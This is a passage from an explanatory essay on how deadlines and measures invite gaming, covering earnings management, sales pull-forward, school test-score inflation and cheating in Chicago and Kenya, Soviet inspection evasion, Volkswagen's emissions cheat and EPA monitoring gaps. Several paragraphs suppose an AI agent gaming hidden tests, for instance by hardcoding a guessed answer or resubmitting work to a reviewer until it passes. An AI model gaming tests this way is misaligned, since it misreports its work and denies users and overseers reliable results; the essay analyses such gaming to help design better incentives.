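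The jump disappeared when Durtschi and Easton used different scaling and samples, but Burgstahler and Chuk reply that this doesn't show scaling created it. Without scaling, Durtschi and Easton's bands were the same width in dollars for every firm. The typical company was worth $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of the sample and nearly $2 billion in the largest, so no single width suits both. Most of the firms near zero were tiny, so they dominated the result. Burgstahler and Chuk kept earnings unscaled but used wider bands for larger firms. They found significant jumps in the three larger groups and an unclear result for the smallest. Burgstahler was defending his own earlier work, but the argument about band width is sound, and scaling can't explain a jump that appears in unscaled earnings.

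A harder problem is that researchers have had trouble finding the accounting entries. Patricia Dechow, Scott Richardson and Irem Tuna compared firms with small profits and firms with small losses in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?* (2003). Discretionary accruals, the part of profit that seems to come from accounting choices, should have been higher in the first group if accrual management had lifted it into profit, but they weren't. The estimates are noisy, so they could have missed some accrual management. Managers could also have used real actions, as the executives in the survey said they preferred to, or worked harder.

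Burgstahler and Chuk cite a 2013 study which found that the jump disappeared after Sarbanes-Oxley. They take this as evidence of earnings management, because the incentives changed in 2002 while the scaling and selection problems stayed the same. The finding does make it unlikely that the jump was purely an artefact. But it also means that the best-known sign of earnings management is largely absent from recent profits. The 15 per cent estimate doesn't show otherwise, because it pools data from 1992 to 2018.

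There is therefore good evidence that larger firms gamed the zero-profit mark before 2002, though how they did it remains unsettled. The pattern later disappeared, which might mean that managers now game less, or that they moved to other targets. Executives in the 2003 survey ranked last year's result for the same quarter and the analysts' forecast as their two most important benchmarks, and a firm can cut research to reach either one even when its profit is far from zero.

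### Selling next quarter's orders at a discount

Pull-forward is a form of real earnings management that leaves clearer evidence, because the firm usually has to pay customers to buy early. Suppose the firm in the first example persuades customers to take $10 million of next quarter's orders now, at 20 per cent off. It collects $8 million for goods that cost $6 million, and the extra $2 million of profit lets it reach its target. Next quarter it loses orders that would have earned $4 million, so profit falls to $14 million. The two quarters together earn $34 million instead of $36 million because of the $2 million discount.

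In the executive survey, 62.5 per cent of executives at technology firms were willing to offer such incentives, compared with 36 per cent elsewhere. The figure was 57 per cent at unprofitable firms and 33 per cent at profitable ones. Some CFOs described a subtler version, in which the company announces a January price rise so that customers will order in December.

In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Ian Larkin measured how much deadline gaming cost a large seller of business software. The company paid an accelerating commission, so the more a salesperson sold in a quarter, the higher the rate on the next sale. Salespeople moved deals into the quarters where they would earn the most and agreed to significantly lower prices to do so. Larkin estimated that this cost the company 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. The estimate comes from one company in an industry where buyers haggle over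 every contract, and firms with fixed prices would presumably lose less.

A made-up case shows the salespeople's motive. A salesperson has two $1 million deals and earns a commission of 5 per cent on the first $1 million in a quarter and 10 per cent above that. Closing both deals in the same quarter earns $150,000, compared with $100,000 for closing one in each quarter. The salesperson gains $50,000 from the timing, while the company bears most of the cost of the discount that makes it possible.

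### Replacing the threshold with a slope

A flat commission would remove that motive. At 7.5 per cent on every sale, the two deals earn the salesperson $150,000 whenever they close. A manager paid 1 per cent of each quarter's profit, instead of a bonus for reaching $20 million, would also have no reason to discount next quarter's orders, since doing so would earn $20,000 now and lose $40,000 three months later. Both schemes work because the rate is constant. Larkin's software company had no single decisive quota, but its rising rates still rewarded salespeople for bunching their deals.

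A bonus that rises in a straight line with profit still rewards cutting research. A manager who cuts $2 million earns an extra $20,000 and may have left by the time the loss appears. The straight-line bonus also gives more managers a reason to cut, as in the earlier 10-hour example. Under the old bonus, a manager already at $25 million had no reason to cut anything, but now every extra dollar of profit raises the bonus. A straight-line bonus therefore works well against moving results between periods, but poorly against neglecting work that the score leaves out.

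Companies also can't smooth out the threshold that worries executives most, because nobody can order investors to react gradually. They can stop giving analysts guidance about future earnings. About 81 per cent of the surveyed firms gave some guidance. Two of the 20 interviewed firms had stopped, but both had been reporting losses for several quarters.

The equivalent for an AI agent is partial credit. Suppose a coding task has 10 hidden tests. Under pass-or-fail grading, an honest repair that passes nine earns 0, the same as an empty file. If the agent games the last test, for instance by writing code that guesses the likely input and returns a fixed answer, its reward rises from 0 to 1. If each test is worth a tenth, the same trick raises the reward only from 0.9 to 1, and training also reinforces the honest work that passed the other nine tests.

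Partial credit can lose this advantage during training. Some widely used methods compare several attempts at the same task, subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the standard deviation. If half the attempts are honest and score 0.9 and half use the trick and score 1, the average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the honest attempts get −1 and the others get +1. Pass-or-fail grading, with rewards of 0 and 1, produces the same results because the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Partial credit helps more when the group also includes attempts that fail badly, because the honest repairs then score above average.

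Partial credit also rewards tricks that cover only some of the tests. A model that fakes three of ten answers gets 0.3 and can learn to fake a fourth, while under pass or fail it would get nothing until it had faked them all. The NetHack agents that collected points on the early levels had a finely graded reward and still didn't try to win. For companies, the main benefit of a straight line is that it makes moving results between periods pointless. That does little for an agent whose episode has no next period to borrow from, though it would matter more for one graded at several checkpoints in a long project.

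For a customer deciding whether to accept finished work, a graded result is valuable mainly as information. A customer who knows that nine tests passed and which one failed can decide whether to use the work, fix it or send it back. But the customer can't learn from these results about faults the tests don't cover.

### Fewer deadlines

Another remedy is to report less often. With half-yearly reports, a company would gain nothing by moving a sale from April to March, because both months would fall in the same period. Good and bad months would also have longer to cancel out, so fewer honest firms would fall just short of their targets. But the deadlines in June and December would remain, and more would depend on each. Fortune (2025) reported the objection that executives who make bad decisions every three months will "likely just make bigger bad decisions every six." It also noted that Amazon,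 Google and Meta report quarterly and still spend billions on long-term projects, though a threshold should affect firms that beat their targets easily less than firms that are close to missing them.

Evidence from countries that changed their reporting rules is mixed. American companies moved from annual to half-yearly to quarterly reports at different times between 1950 and 1970. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) found that they invested substantially less after they began reporting more often. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Ernstberger and colleagues, 2017) found that real earnings management increased when the European Union introduced quarterly statements.

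By contrast, Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal (one of the three researchers behind the executive survey) found that Britain's quarterly reporting rule, in force from 2007 to 2014, had no material effect on investment when it began or ended. Fewer than 10 per cent of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015. The rule required only a short statement, often without a profit figure, so it was less demanding than American quarterly reporting. Investment is also an indirect measure of gaming, because a firm can offer discounts to meet a target without cutting any projects.

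Regulators have to weigh any reduction in gaming against what investors lose when companies report less often. Texas McCombs' *What's the Frequency?* describes research by the accounting professor Yong Yu, who found that more frequent reports help investors predict earnings and price shares. ESSEC Knowledge's *The corporate heartbeat* adds that longer gaps between reports could give insiders more time to trade on what they know and raise the return investors demand.

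The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed on 5 May 2026 to let companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Quarterly reporting would remain the default. The SEC had asked for comments on reporting frequency in 2018 but left the rule unchanged.

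Opposition to the SEC's plan for semi-annual reporting has been heavy. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that three professional bodies for investment advisers, financial planners and analysts warned of wider information gaps and higher costs. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page, *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), puts the number of public comments above 200,000 and cites an Ohio State University tracker that counted 99 per cent of them as opposed. People who respond to a campaign are not a representative sample of investors, and the SEC's chairman reportedly attributed the letters to a misunderstanding. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported a group of Wharton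 professors' view that it overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

Because the American plan is optional, its effect on gaming would depend on how many companies used it. If most kept publishing quarterly results, as British companies did, analysts would still forecast each quarter and CFOs would face the same targets.

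## Schools and teaching to the test

Exams give schools a deadline, much as quarterly reports do for companies. In the United States, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test younger pupils every year, rate schools on the results and intervene where scores didn't improve enough. Researchers can check for deadline gaming more directly in schools than in companies, because pupils can sit a second test that doesn't affect anyone's pay or job.

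### From teaching the subject to changing the answers

A maths teacher can raise a class's exam marks in ways that differ greatly in lasting value. Teaching the whole subject better raises marks on this exam and on any other fair one. Concentrating on topics that usually come up, such as fractions, also teaches pupils real maths, but they may learn less geometry. Drilling the question format, such as by practising how to rule out unlikely answers, helps mainly on exams with the same format. Changing pupils' answers after they hand them in is fraud and teaches them nothing.

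Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, uses the term "score inflation" for rises in scores that are much larger than the rise in learning (interviewed in Hough, 2018, *Testing. Testing. 1-2-3*). In Education Week (2008), he explains it by comparing an exam, which is a small sample of a large subject, to a political poll. A poll of 1,000 voters stops being a good guide to the country if a party finds out who they are and campaigns only among them.

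A vocabulary test shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the test has 40 words, drawn from 5,000 that pupils are meant to learn. A pupil who knows 3,000 of the 5,000 should get about 24 right, or 60 per cent, which accurately reflects the pupil's vocabulary. If the teacher knows the list and drills the other 16 words, the score rises to 100 per cent, while the share of the 5,000 words that the pupil knows rises only to 60.3 per cent. Scores can be inflated in this way even when every word on the test is worth knowing.

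Some gains fade before the next exam. *Cramming* (Gilraine and Penney, 2021) studied a rule that let students who failed an exam retake it soon after. Test-focused teaching raised scores on the retake, but a large part of the gain later faded. Schools have also tried methods that involve no teaching. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) cites research finding that schools tried to increase pupils' calorie intake on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing periods.

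In AFT's *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability*, Koretz argues that score inflation varies between schools, so authorities sometimes reward the wrong schools and copy the wrong methods. Uniform inflation would do less harm because schools would keep their places in the rankings. Koretz adds that inflation seems to be greater in schools with many disadvantaged pupils, which makes the achievement gap between rich and poor pupils appear to close faster than it does. He acknowledges in Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* that research on this point is limited.

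### Two tests in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago began attaching serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam that many American districts used. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades who scored too low had to attend summer school, and those who failed again usually had to repeat the year. The district also put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and could eventually replace the school's staff. Pupils also took a state exam that carried no such penalties.

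The economist Brian Jacob compared results on the two exams. His summary of the research, *High Stakes in Chicago* (Education Next), reports that by 2000 Iowa scores were higher than earlier trends predicted, by about 0.3 standard deviations in maths and 0.2 in reading. A gain of 0.3 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Scores in comparable Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat from 1996 to 2000, so a national improvement probably doesn't explain the rise.

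Chicago's scores on the state exam also improved relative to those of other Illinois cities during the 1990s, but in the third and sixth grades the improvement had begun before the new policy and didn't speed up afterward. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, concluded that the policy had not raised younger pupils' scores on the state exam, and that the Iowa gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort.

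It is hard to tell how much of the difference was score inflation. The Iowa test put more weight on computation and the state exam more on problem-solving. Pupils may also have stopped trying on the state exam once only the Iowa test counted, which would have widened the gap even if everything they had learned was useful on both.

Jacob therefore also looked at individual questions on the Iowa test. Pupils improved by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving, which suggests that maths teachers concentrated on the topics with the most marks. In reading, the gains were about 5 points on every type of question. Eighth-graders also left fewer questions blank, and the share who finished the whole maths exam rose from 58 per cent in 1994 to nearly 63 per cent in 1998. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so guessing could only help. But pupils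 also correctly answered a larger share of the questions they attempted, and Jacob estimates that guessing explains only a small part of the gains.

Jacob also found that teachers placed more pupils in special education, held some back before the grades in which the test counted, and moved effort away from science and social studies. Counting how many pupils pass creates another distortion, because teachers have a reason to help pupils near the pass mark but little reason to give extra help to those far above it or those with no hope of reaching it soon. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) studied this distortion using Chicago scores.

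### Altered answer sheets

Some Chicago teachers and administrators raised scores by cheating. Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt looked for evidence of it in test answers from more than 35,000 classrooms between 1993 and 1999. If a teacher had changed answers, they expected the class to make a large gain that year and an unusually small one the next. They also expected strange answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a block of questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

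Either sign can have an innocent cause. A talented teacher may produce a large gain, and a class that spent months on fractions may answer those questions alike. But in ordinary classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated, so if 5 per cent of classrooms show each sign by chance, only 2 or 3 in 1,000 should show both. On any one subject test, Jacob and Levitt found about 11 more per 1,000 than chance would explain. They estimated that 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year cheated on at least one of the four subject tests. That is probably too low, because when they tested their method by altering six answers for half of a class, it detected the changes less than 60 per cent of the time.

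The Chicago schools allowed a check in 2002. A few weeks after the spring exam, over 100 classrooms took another test that teachers could not interfere with. The table shows reading gains since the previous spring, in test points.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
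| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (maths and reading combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classrooms fell from twice the citywide average gain of 14.3 to slightly below it. Bad luck on the retest can't easily explain the drop, because classrooms with large gains and normal answers kept their full gains. The teachers in the second group appear to be weak teachers who cheated to hide poor results.

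Cheating also responded to incentives. After 1996 it rose in low-scoring classrooms but not in average or high-scoring ones. For a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and the promotion rule by about 0.65. The overall rate was 1.1 per cent. Yet Chicago didn't replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years. Koretz told Tes that a test can become high-stakes without any concrete reward or punishment, as long as teachers think the scores are what will matter for them.

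### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Chicago introduced its policy everywhere at once, so Jacob had to estimate what would have happened without it. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial. A Dutch charity chose 50 of 100 struggling primary schools in western Kenya and for two years offered their teachers prizes based on each school's results in the government's district exams. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary.

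The charity didn't want teachers to push weak pupils out, so it gave very low marks to pupils who missed an exam. On most papers an absent pupil got 15 out of 100, while guessing would have earned about 25. Teachers could therefore raise the school's score just by getting more pupils to turn up.

By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that determined the prizes. About two thirds of that, or roughly 0.14 standard deviations, arose because seven more pupils in every hundred took the exam. Under the formula, an average pupil who took the exam scored 38, compared with about 13 for one who stayed away, a difference of roughly two standard deviations. The other 0.08 came from better marks among pupils who took the exam. The drop-out rate did not change.

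The charity also gave pupils its own exams, which didn't count toward the prizes. In the second year, pupils in prize schools did 0.14 standard deviations better than the comparison group on the government exams and 0.02 worse on the charity's. This suggests score inflation, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal effects on both. The charity's exam that year was also mostly fill-in-the-blank, while nearly all of the government papers were multiple choice. Pupils in prize schools did relatively better on the few hard multiple-choice questions in the charity's English exam, which suggests they had learned some exam technique.

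Teachers' behaviour is stronger evidence that the prizes had a narrow effect. Headmasters in prize schools reported more exam preparation sessions, but teachers were absent about as often as before. Three quarters of the teachers surveyed said they were setting more homework because of the programme, though pupils reported no increase.

The prize schools' advantage on the formula almost disappeared in the year after the programme ended. Exam attendance also returned to normal once teachers had no reason to encourage it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that pupils forgot what they had learned. Among pupils who took the government exams, the estimated gain fell from 0.14 to 0.09, but so many pupils had left the sample that Glewwe and colleagues couldn't tell whether those who remained had kept all of their gains or none.

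A similar trial in India had more encouraging results. According to Glewwe and colleagues, teacher bonuses there raised scores on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and in subjects that didn't count towards the bonus. Some of those questions were multiple choice, so better exam technique might explain some of the gains.

### Calculus and the courses after it

A different exam taken in the same month can reveal narrow preparation, but not whether pupils will remember the material. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used later courses to measure retention at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to instructors in its required courses. All introductory calculus students take the same exams, and the instructors divide the marking by question, so no instructor can mark their own class leniently. Students must then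 take further maths and engineering courses, whether or not they liked calculus.

Carrell and West estimated each instructor's effect on calculus marks, a, and on marks in the later courses, b. They related the two as

b = ρa + φ,

where ρ is the share of the first effect that lasts and φ is useful learning that the calculus exam did not detect. If everything that raised calculus marks were equally useful later, ρ would be 1, and if it all faded, ρ would be 0. Their estimate was −0.14. Studies of schoolteachers that they cite found that between 20 and 50 per cent of the effect on test scores lasted into the following year.

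Whether instructors were judged by marks in calculus or in later courses, one who was a standard deviation better than average raised those marks by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. But the instructors who did most to raise calculus marks were generally not the ones who did most to raise later marks. Senior professors' students did worse in calculus but better in later courses than junior lecturers' students. Students gave higher ratings to instructors who raised calculus marks. The instructor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh for calculus marks and sixth in the ratings.

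Carrell and West conclude that instructors who raise current marks harm their students' later performance on average. Their evidence for harm is weak, because the negative relationship between an instructor's effect on calculus marks and the effect on performance in later courses is not statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that the first effect did not predict the second.

The instructors could see the exam in advance, as an AI agent can when its tests are in the code it is editing. Junior lecturers may have taught closely to that exam while senior professors covered more of the subject, or students may have picked up different study habits. Carrell and West did not test the effect of tying instructors' pay to marks, so their study shows that the deadline score and lasting value can differ, but not that a reward caused the difference.

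### What a second measure can detect

These four studies all use a second measure that carries no reward. Real learning should raise both scores, while gaming should raise mainly the rewarded one, because nobody has a reason to game the other. Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* also found considerable score inflation well beyond Chicago, in several American states, by comparing the states' own exams with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes national test.

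A second measure can detect different problems depending on how it differs from the first. The Chicago retest was good at exposing altered answers, but it would probably have missed drilling, because drilled pupils should do well again on a similar exam a few weeks later. The charity's exam in Kenya could detect drilling because it used another format. Results in later courses can also reveal forgetting, but they take months to arrive, and in most colleges students who disliked calculus would avoid those courses.

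The second measure also has to stay unrewarded. Chicago's state exam had no formal consequences before 1996, but newspapers published the results every year, so schools still had some reason to prepare for it. But if nobody cares about a test, pupils may not try, and their low scores will make real gains on the other exam look inflated.

### One test for pay and another for knowledge

The economist Derek Neal has proposed using separate tests for these two purposes. Measuring whether pupils know more than they did five years ago requires a test with much the same format and difficulty each year. That also makes the test predictable, so it is a bad basis for pay. Authorities would use a stable test to measure knowledge and attach no rewards to it. Teachers' pay would depend on another test, with entirely new questions each year.

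Neal and Gadi Barlevy worked out how to set teachers' pay without making the pay test comparable between years. Their scheme ranks each pupil against pupils elsewhere who started from a similar level, and bases the teacher's pay on those ranks. If a pupil beats 60 of 100 such pupils, the teacher gets credit for 60 per cent, however hard that year's questions were. The scheme also removes the sharp threshold at a pass mark, because overtaking one more pupil is worth the same anywhere in the ranking. Teachers have no reason to hold back as Soviet managers did, because a good result this year doesn't raise the standard for the pupils who arrive next year.

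New questions make drilling old ones less useful, but teachers can still neglect anything an exam can't cover, such as a long research project. Ranking also makes teachers compete, so those in different schools have less reason to share good lessons. The stable test can still be used to check the pay test. If ranks reward real teaching, scores on the stable test should rise after the scheme begins.

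### When teaching to the test is a good idea

In Education Next, Jacob defends narrow gains, arguing that a pupil who gets better at adding fractions has learned something valuable even if an exam with more geometry doesn't reflect it. He suggests counting a gain as meaningful if it comes from a better understanding of something educationally important. By that standard, many of Chicago's gains may have been worthwhile. Low-scoring schools improved in problem-solving as well as computation, and the city's results on the state exam kept rising. But this defence doesn't cover altered answers or lucky guesses, and it doesn't show whether pupils lost more in science than they gained in arithmetic.

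Schools should teach to the test when the test requires the whole skill that people want. A child who has trained only to pass a 200-metre swimming test can still swim 200 metres. Announcing a few topics in advance can also make sense if pupils would otherwise learn very little, as the economist Edward Lazear argued. But scores on the 40-word vocabulary test would be easy to inflate however well somebody chose the words. For this reason, Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* that matching exams to the curriculum isn't enough. He also recommends designing tests whose scores are harder to inflate, setting targets that schools can reach, using several measures and giving professional judgement a role.

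The best evidence for judging teachers by test scores comes from pupils' adult lives. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff linked school records from a large American city to tax records. They found that one year with a teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased pupils' earnings at age 28 by about 1.3 per cent and made them more likely to go to college. The effect on test scores had mostly faded within a few years, so fading scores do not prove that the original gain was worthless. The Kenyan results therefore call for caution, since nobody in that trial measured how the pupils fared as adults.

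Teachers in Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff's study were not paid or dismissed according to their pupils' scores, so the results show that good teachers tend to raise scores when they have little reason to game them. Paying teachers for scores would also encourage drilling and cheating, which could weaken the link between scores and adult earnings. The three economists make this point, citing Jacob and Levitt's work on cheating.

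## Work done to pass inspection

Inspectors, like examiners, see only part of what they judge. A factory manager who knows when inspectors will come can behave well during the visit. One who knows where they look can send bad goods out another way, and one who knows how they decide can concentrate on getting their approval. Soviet managers did all three within four months of the start of a quality campaign in January 1987.

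### The quality campaign of 1987

Soviet factories had their own quality departments, but the staff depended on the director whose output they checked. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) describes an armament factory where the head of quality would pass defective goods only if the director ordered it in writing. The director backed down, but fired the head of quality two months later.

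In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev's government placed inspectors who were independent of the factories in about 1,500 enterprises, which made a fifth of Soviet industrial output and 60 per cent of the country's civilian machinery. The system was called *gospriyemka*, or state acceptance. When inspectors rejected goods, managers and workers could lose the bonuses that made up much of their pay. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987) covers the system's first six months, relying mainly on Soviet newspapers.

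Industrial output in January and February was lower than a year earlier. Severe weather and transport problems were partly responsible, but inspectors were also rejecting many goods, and the backlog of rejects averaged 10 to 20 per cent of production. Gorbachev acknowledged in April that workers at some plants had lost 20 to 30 per cent of their wages. The head of one work brigade wrote in an open letter that 20 people had retired in two months and a few dozen had applied for jobs elsewhere. There were also strikes, which were almost unheard of in the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Economy Slowly Improving, Gorbachev Says* reports that Gorbachev admitted to work stoppages in the campaign's first month.

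Workers often lost wages for other people's mistakes. A Communist Party journal attributed only 20 per cent of quality problems to workers and the rest to management. Many factories also depended on parts from suppliers that had no state inspectors.

Some factories did improve. Workers began consulting technical standards that no one had opened for years, a Moscow plant added a better finishing process for its drills, and inspectors helped managers trace where defects came from. But by March, with the first quarter about to end and many factories far behind on their plans, others were finding ways around the inspectors.

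Some enterprises exploited the timing of inspections. One delayed its quality checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. In at least four factories, managers called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, delivered the output straight to customers and counted it towards the month's plan.

Others bypassed the inspection. A factory in Latvia sent bicycles and mopeds that failed in March back to the workshop, supposedly for repair, but then shipped them to shops and counted them in its first-quarter output. The director of a machine-building plant saved approval stamps from earlier goods and attached them to rejected ones. Managers who repeatedly released bad products could face criminal charges, but no law covered getting around an inspection.

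Inspectors also lowered their standards, sometimes officially. A television factory in Vitebsk persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they would report. An instrument plant near Moscow obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its specifications in five months so it could keep making substandard goods. A troubled workshop elsewhere got outside the inspection system by leaving its parent enterprise and becoming an "independent" organisation. The CIA could not tell whether the government had quietly decided to relax its demands or the factories had forced it to.

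Rejections fell by 20 per cent in the second quarter, and officials presented this as a success. The fall could have come from better goods or from weaker inspection. One Moscow woman saved for three years to buy a colour television. It came with a state inspection stamp, but its legs were different lengths and the screen went blank after an hour and a half.

Newspapers print striking cases, so these examples can't show how common evasion was. But they come from many industries and republics, and senior Soviet leaders also complained publicly about evasion. The government still planned to add 727 enterprises in January 1988.

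### Trying again until it passes

At the end of March 1987, one plant sent the same defective industrial scales to an inspector four times in a day, and the worn-down inspector finally passed them.

Resubmitting a bad item until it passes can work even against an inspector who never tires. If the item has a 30 per cent chance of passing each time, the chance that it fails four times in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 per cent, so it has a 76 per cent chance of passing at least once. To keep that chance down to 30 per cent over four tries, the inspector would have to pass a bad item less than 9 per cent of the time on each try.

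The effect on customers depends on how many items are bad to begin with. If 20 items in every 100 are bad, and good items pass 95 per cent of the time, a single inspection passes 6 bad items and 76 good ones, so about 7 per cent of what customers receive is bad. With four tries, about 15 bad items and almost all 80 good ones pass, and the bad share rises to 16 per cent.

Retrying can also be cheaper than repairing. If each submission costs the factory 10 rubles, a bad item takes 3.3 tries on average to pass, which costs 33 rubles. A repaired item takes barely more than one try and costs about 11 rubles to submit. Repairing the item saves money only if the repair costs less than about 23 rubles. If resubmitting is free, the factory has no financial reason to repair anything.

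In 1987, a machine-tool plant at Lyubertsy, near Moscow, addressed this sensibly by making workers' bonuses depend on whether their output passed on the first, second or third try. In the example, if each failed try reduced the bonus by 50 rubles, it would be worth paying up to about 137 rubles for a repair.

These calculations assume that each inspection is independent. An inspector who spots a crack in the morning will probably look for it in the afternoon, so real retries should help less than calculated. The inspector of the scales, though, seems to have known about the fault and given in anyway. For software, the danger is greatest when a person or an AI model reviews the work and might reach a different verdict on a second reading. An automatic test usually gives the same code the same result, so resubmitting it unchanged gains little.

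### Inspectors who answered to the buyer

Gorbachev's campaign copied a system that the Soviet armed forces had used since 1930. *Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000) describes the inspectors that the defence ministry stationed permanently in arms factories. By 1940 the ministry had more than 20,000 of them, perhaps 30 to 50 in a typical workplace. They could watch production at any stage, test the finished weapons and reject them. They answered only to the ministry, whose soldiers would have to fight with the weapons the inspectors accepted.

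Military inspectors were much stricter than the factories' own staff. One munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases in the first nine months of 1940, and its quality department scrapped 2.7 per cent of them. According to Markevich and Harrison, the military inspector then scrapped a further 10.5 per cent.

Military inspectors were also harder to wear down than the inspector of the scales. In the first two months of 1934, a gun factory in Tula made 3,000 carbines and presented them for acceptance 23,000 times, an average of almost eight times each. The inspectors accepted only 800. If a carbine had had a 30 per cent chance of passing at each attempt, about 94 per cent would have passed within eight attempts.

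Factories tried to win the inspectors over. In the early 1930s many set up bonus funds for military inspectors, usually paying them according to the quantity of goods they accepted. The government banned these payments in 1934. Managers then offered inspectors flats, furniture and cars, and wrote to the ministry praising their work, until the defence minister banned favours of any kind in 1938. Markevich and Harrison searched the archives for prosecutions and found only one attempted bribe, by a director with an urgent order of aerial munitions for Spain. This may be because inspectors were fairly honest, since the army paid them well and gave them a light workload. But the ministry may also have tolerated corruption, or the relevant files may still be secret.

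A more serious weakness was that the army needed the weapons and had nowhere else to buy them. In 1942 only 7 per cent of the tanks it accepted from one large factory were free of defects, rising to 49 per cent by 1945. Across the industry in July 1943, inspectors eventually accepted 99 per cent of the tanks that factories supplied, often after repeated tests. Accepting faulty tanks may have been right during a war, when a faulty tank could be more useful than none.

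Markevich and Harrison describe this bargaining with a small model. The army expects each batch to be better than the last by an amount γ, and it rejects goods in proportion β to how far they fall short. The factory improves its work by α for each unit of rejection. Once quality settles down, the army rejects a share βγ of the goods, and their quality is

q + αβγ,

where q is what the factory would make if nobody ever rejected anything. So if the army stops rejecting goods (β = 0) or stops asking for improvement (γ = 0), quality falls back to q. A low rejection rate could therefore mean that the inspectors have given up, which is another reason to doubt the official good news of 1987.

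Having inspectors work for the buyer also helped only with the problems the buyer cared about. Military inspectors were fairly firm on quality but careless about deadlines. In 1944 an inspector and a factory director signed a cable reporting that the factory had met 101.5 per cent of its April plan, though both knew that the figure included work from May. The army's supply officers had purchasing plans of their own to meet, so they often sided with the factory and left the combat troops to complain about the defects. Inspectors almost never faced a penalty for accepting bad goods, even when aircraft crashed.

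Harrison and Simonov conclude that the system "worked, but not well". It obtained good weapons by making and rejecting a great many, and it failed to control their cost. It also relied on the arms industry having first choice of materials and skilled workers. They say the civilian version was ineffective because not every factory in the country could have first choice at once. The civilian inspectors were also at a disadvantage because they worked for the state and would never have to ride the mopeds themselves.

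### Clean on the day of the test

Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The American authorities made the scheme public in September 2015, after university researchers had measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads. More frequent laboratory tests would not have exposed the scheme, because the cars would have passed every one.

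A subtler version of the same behaviour affects air quality in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles, and counties that exceed them face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for roads. To save money, many monitoring sites measure the air on only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite readings to estimate pollution on the other five days.

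The air around sites monitored every sixth day was 1.6 per cent dirtier on unmonitored days, which is about the difference between weekdays and weekends. Since nothing else in nature or business runs on a six-day cycle, the monitoring schedule is the obvious explanation. In support of this, Zou found no such gap at sites that measured the air every day, or at monitors on the same six-day schedule for pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared.

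The average conceals a much larger effect in places with something to lose. After a month in which a county's particle level had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the gap was over 7 per cent. When the air had recently been clean, there was almost none. Suppose a monitor records an average of 14.5, and the air is 7 per cent dirtier on the five days it misses. The true average is then about 15.3, so a county that breaks the limit appears to meet it. (The official limit applies to a three-year average, and a gap of 7 per cent would be unlikely to last that long.)

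Coordinating many factories for one day would be difficult, so Zou looked for signs that local governments were involved. When cities expect bad air, they issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That amounts to about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232, so the warnings can explain only part of the gap. Areas with large gaps also tended to have many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can presumably slow down for a day more easily than other factories.

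Much of this gaming seems to have done some good. When monitors closed, pollution rose on the days they had monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days without shifting them to other days, so people breathed slightly cleaner air one day in six. The harm came from the misleading record, which could let a county avoid stricter rules that would have cleaned its air all week.

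Measuring more often appears to help. At sites with one monitored day in three, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant. Measuring every day at all the one-in-six sites would cost about $12 million more a year. Random dates would also stop people planning around the calendar. Randomised trials of audits have tested related ideas on factories.

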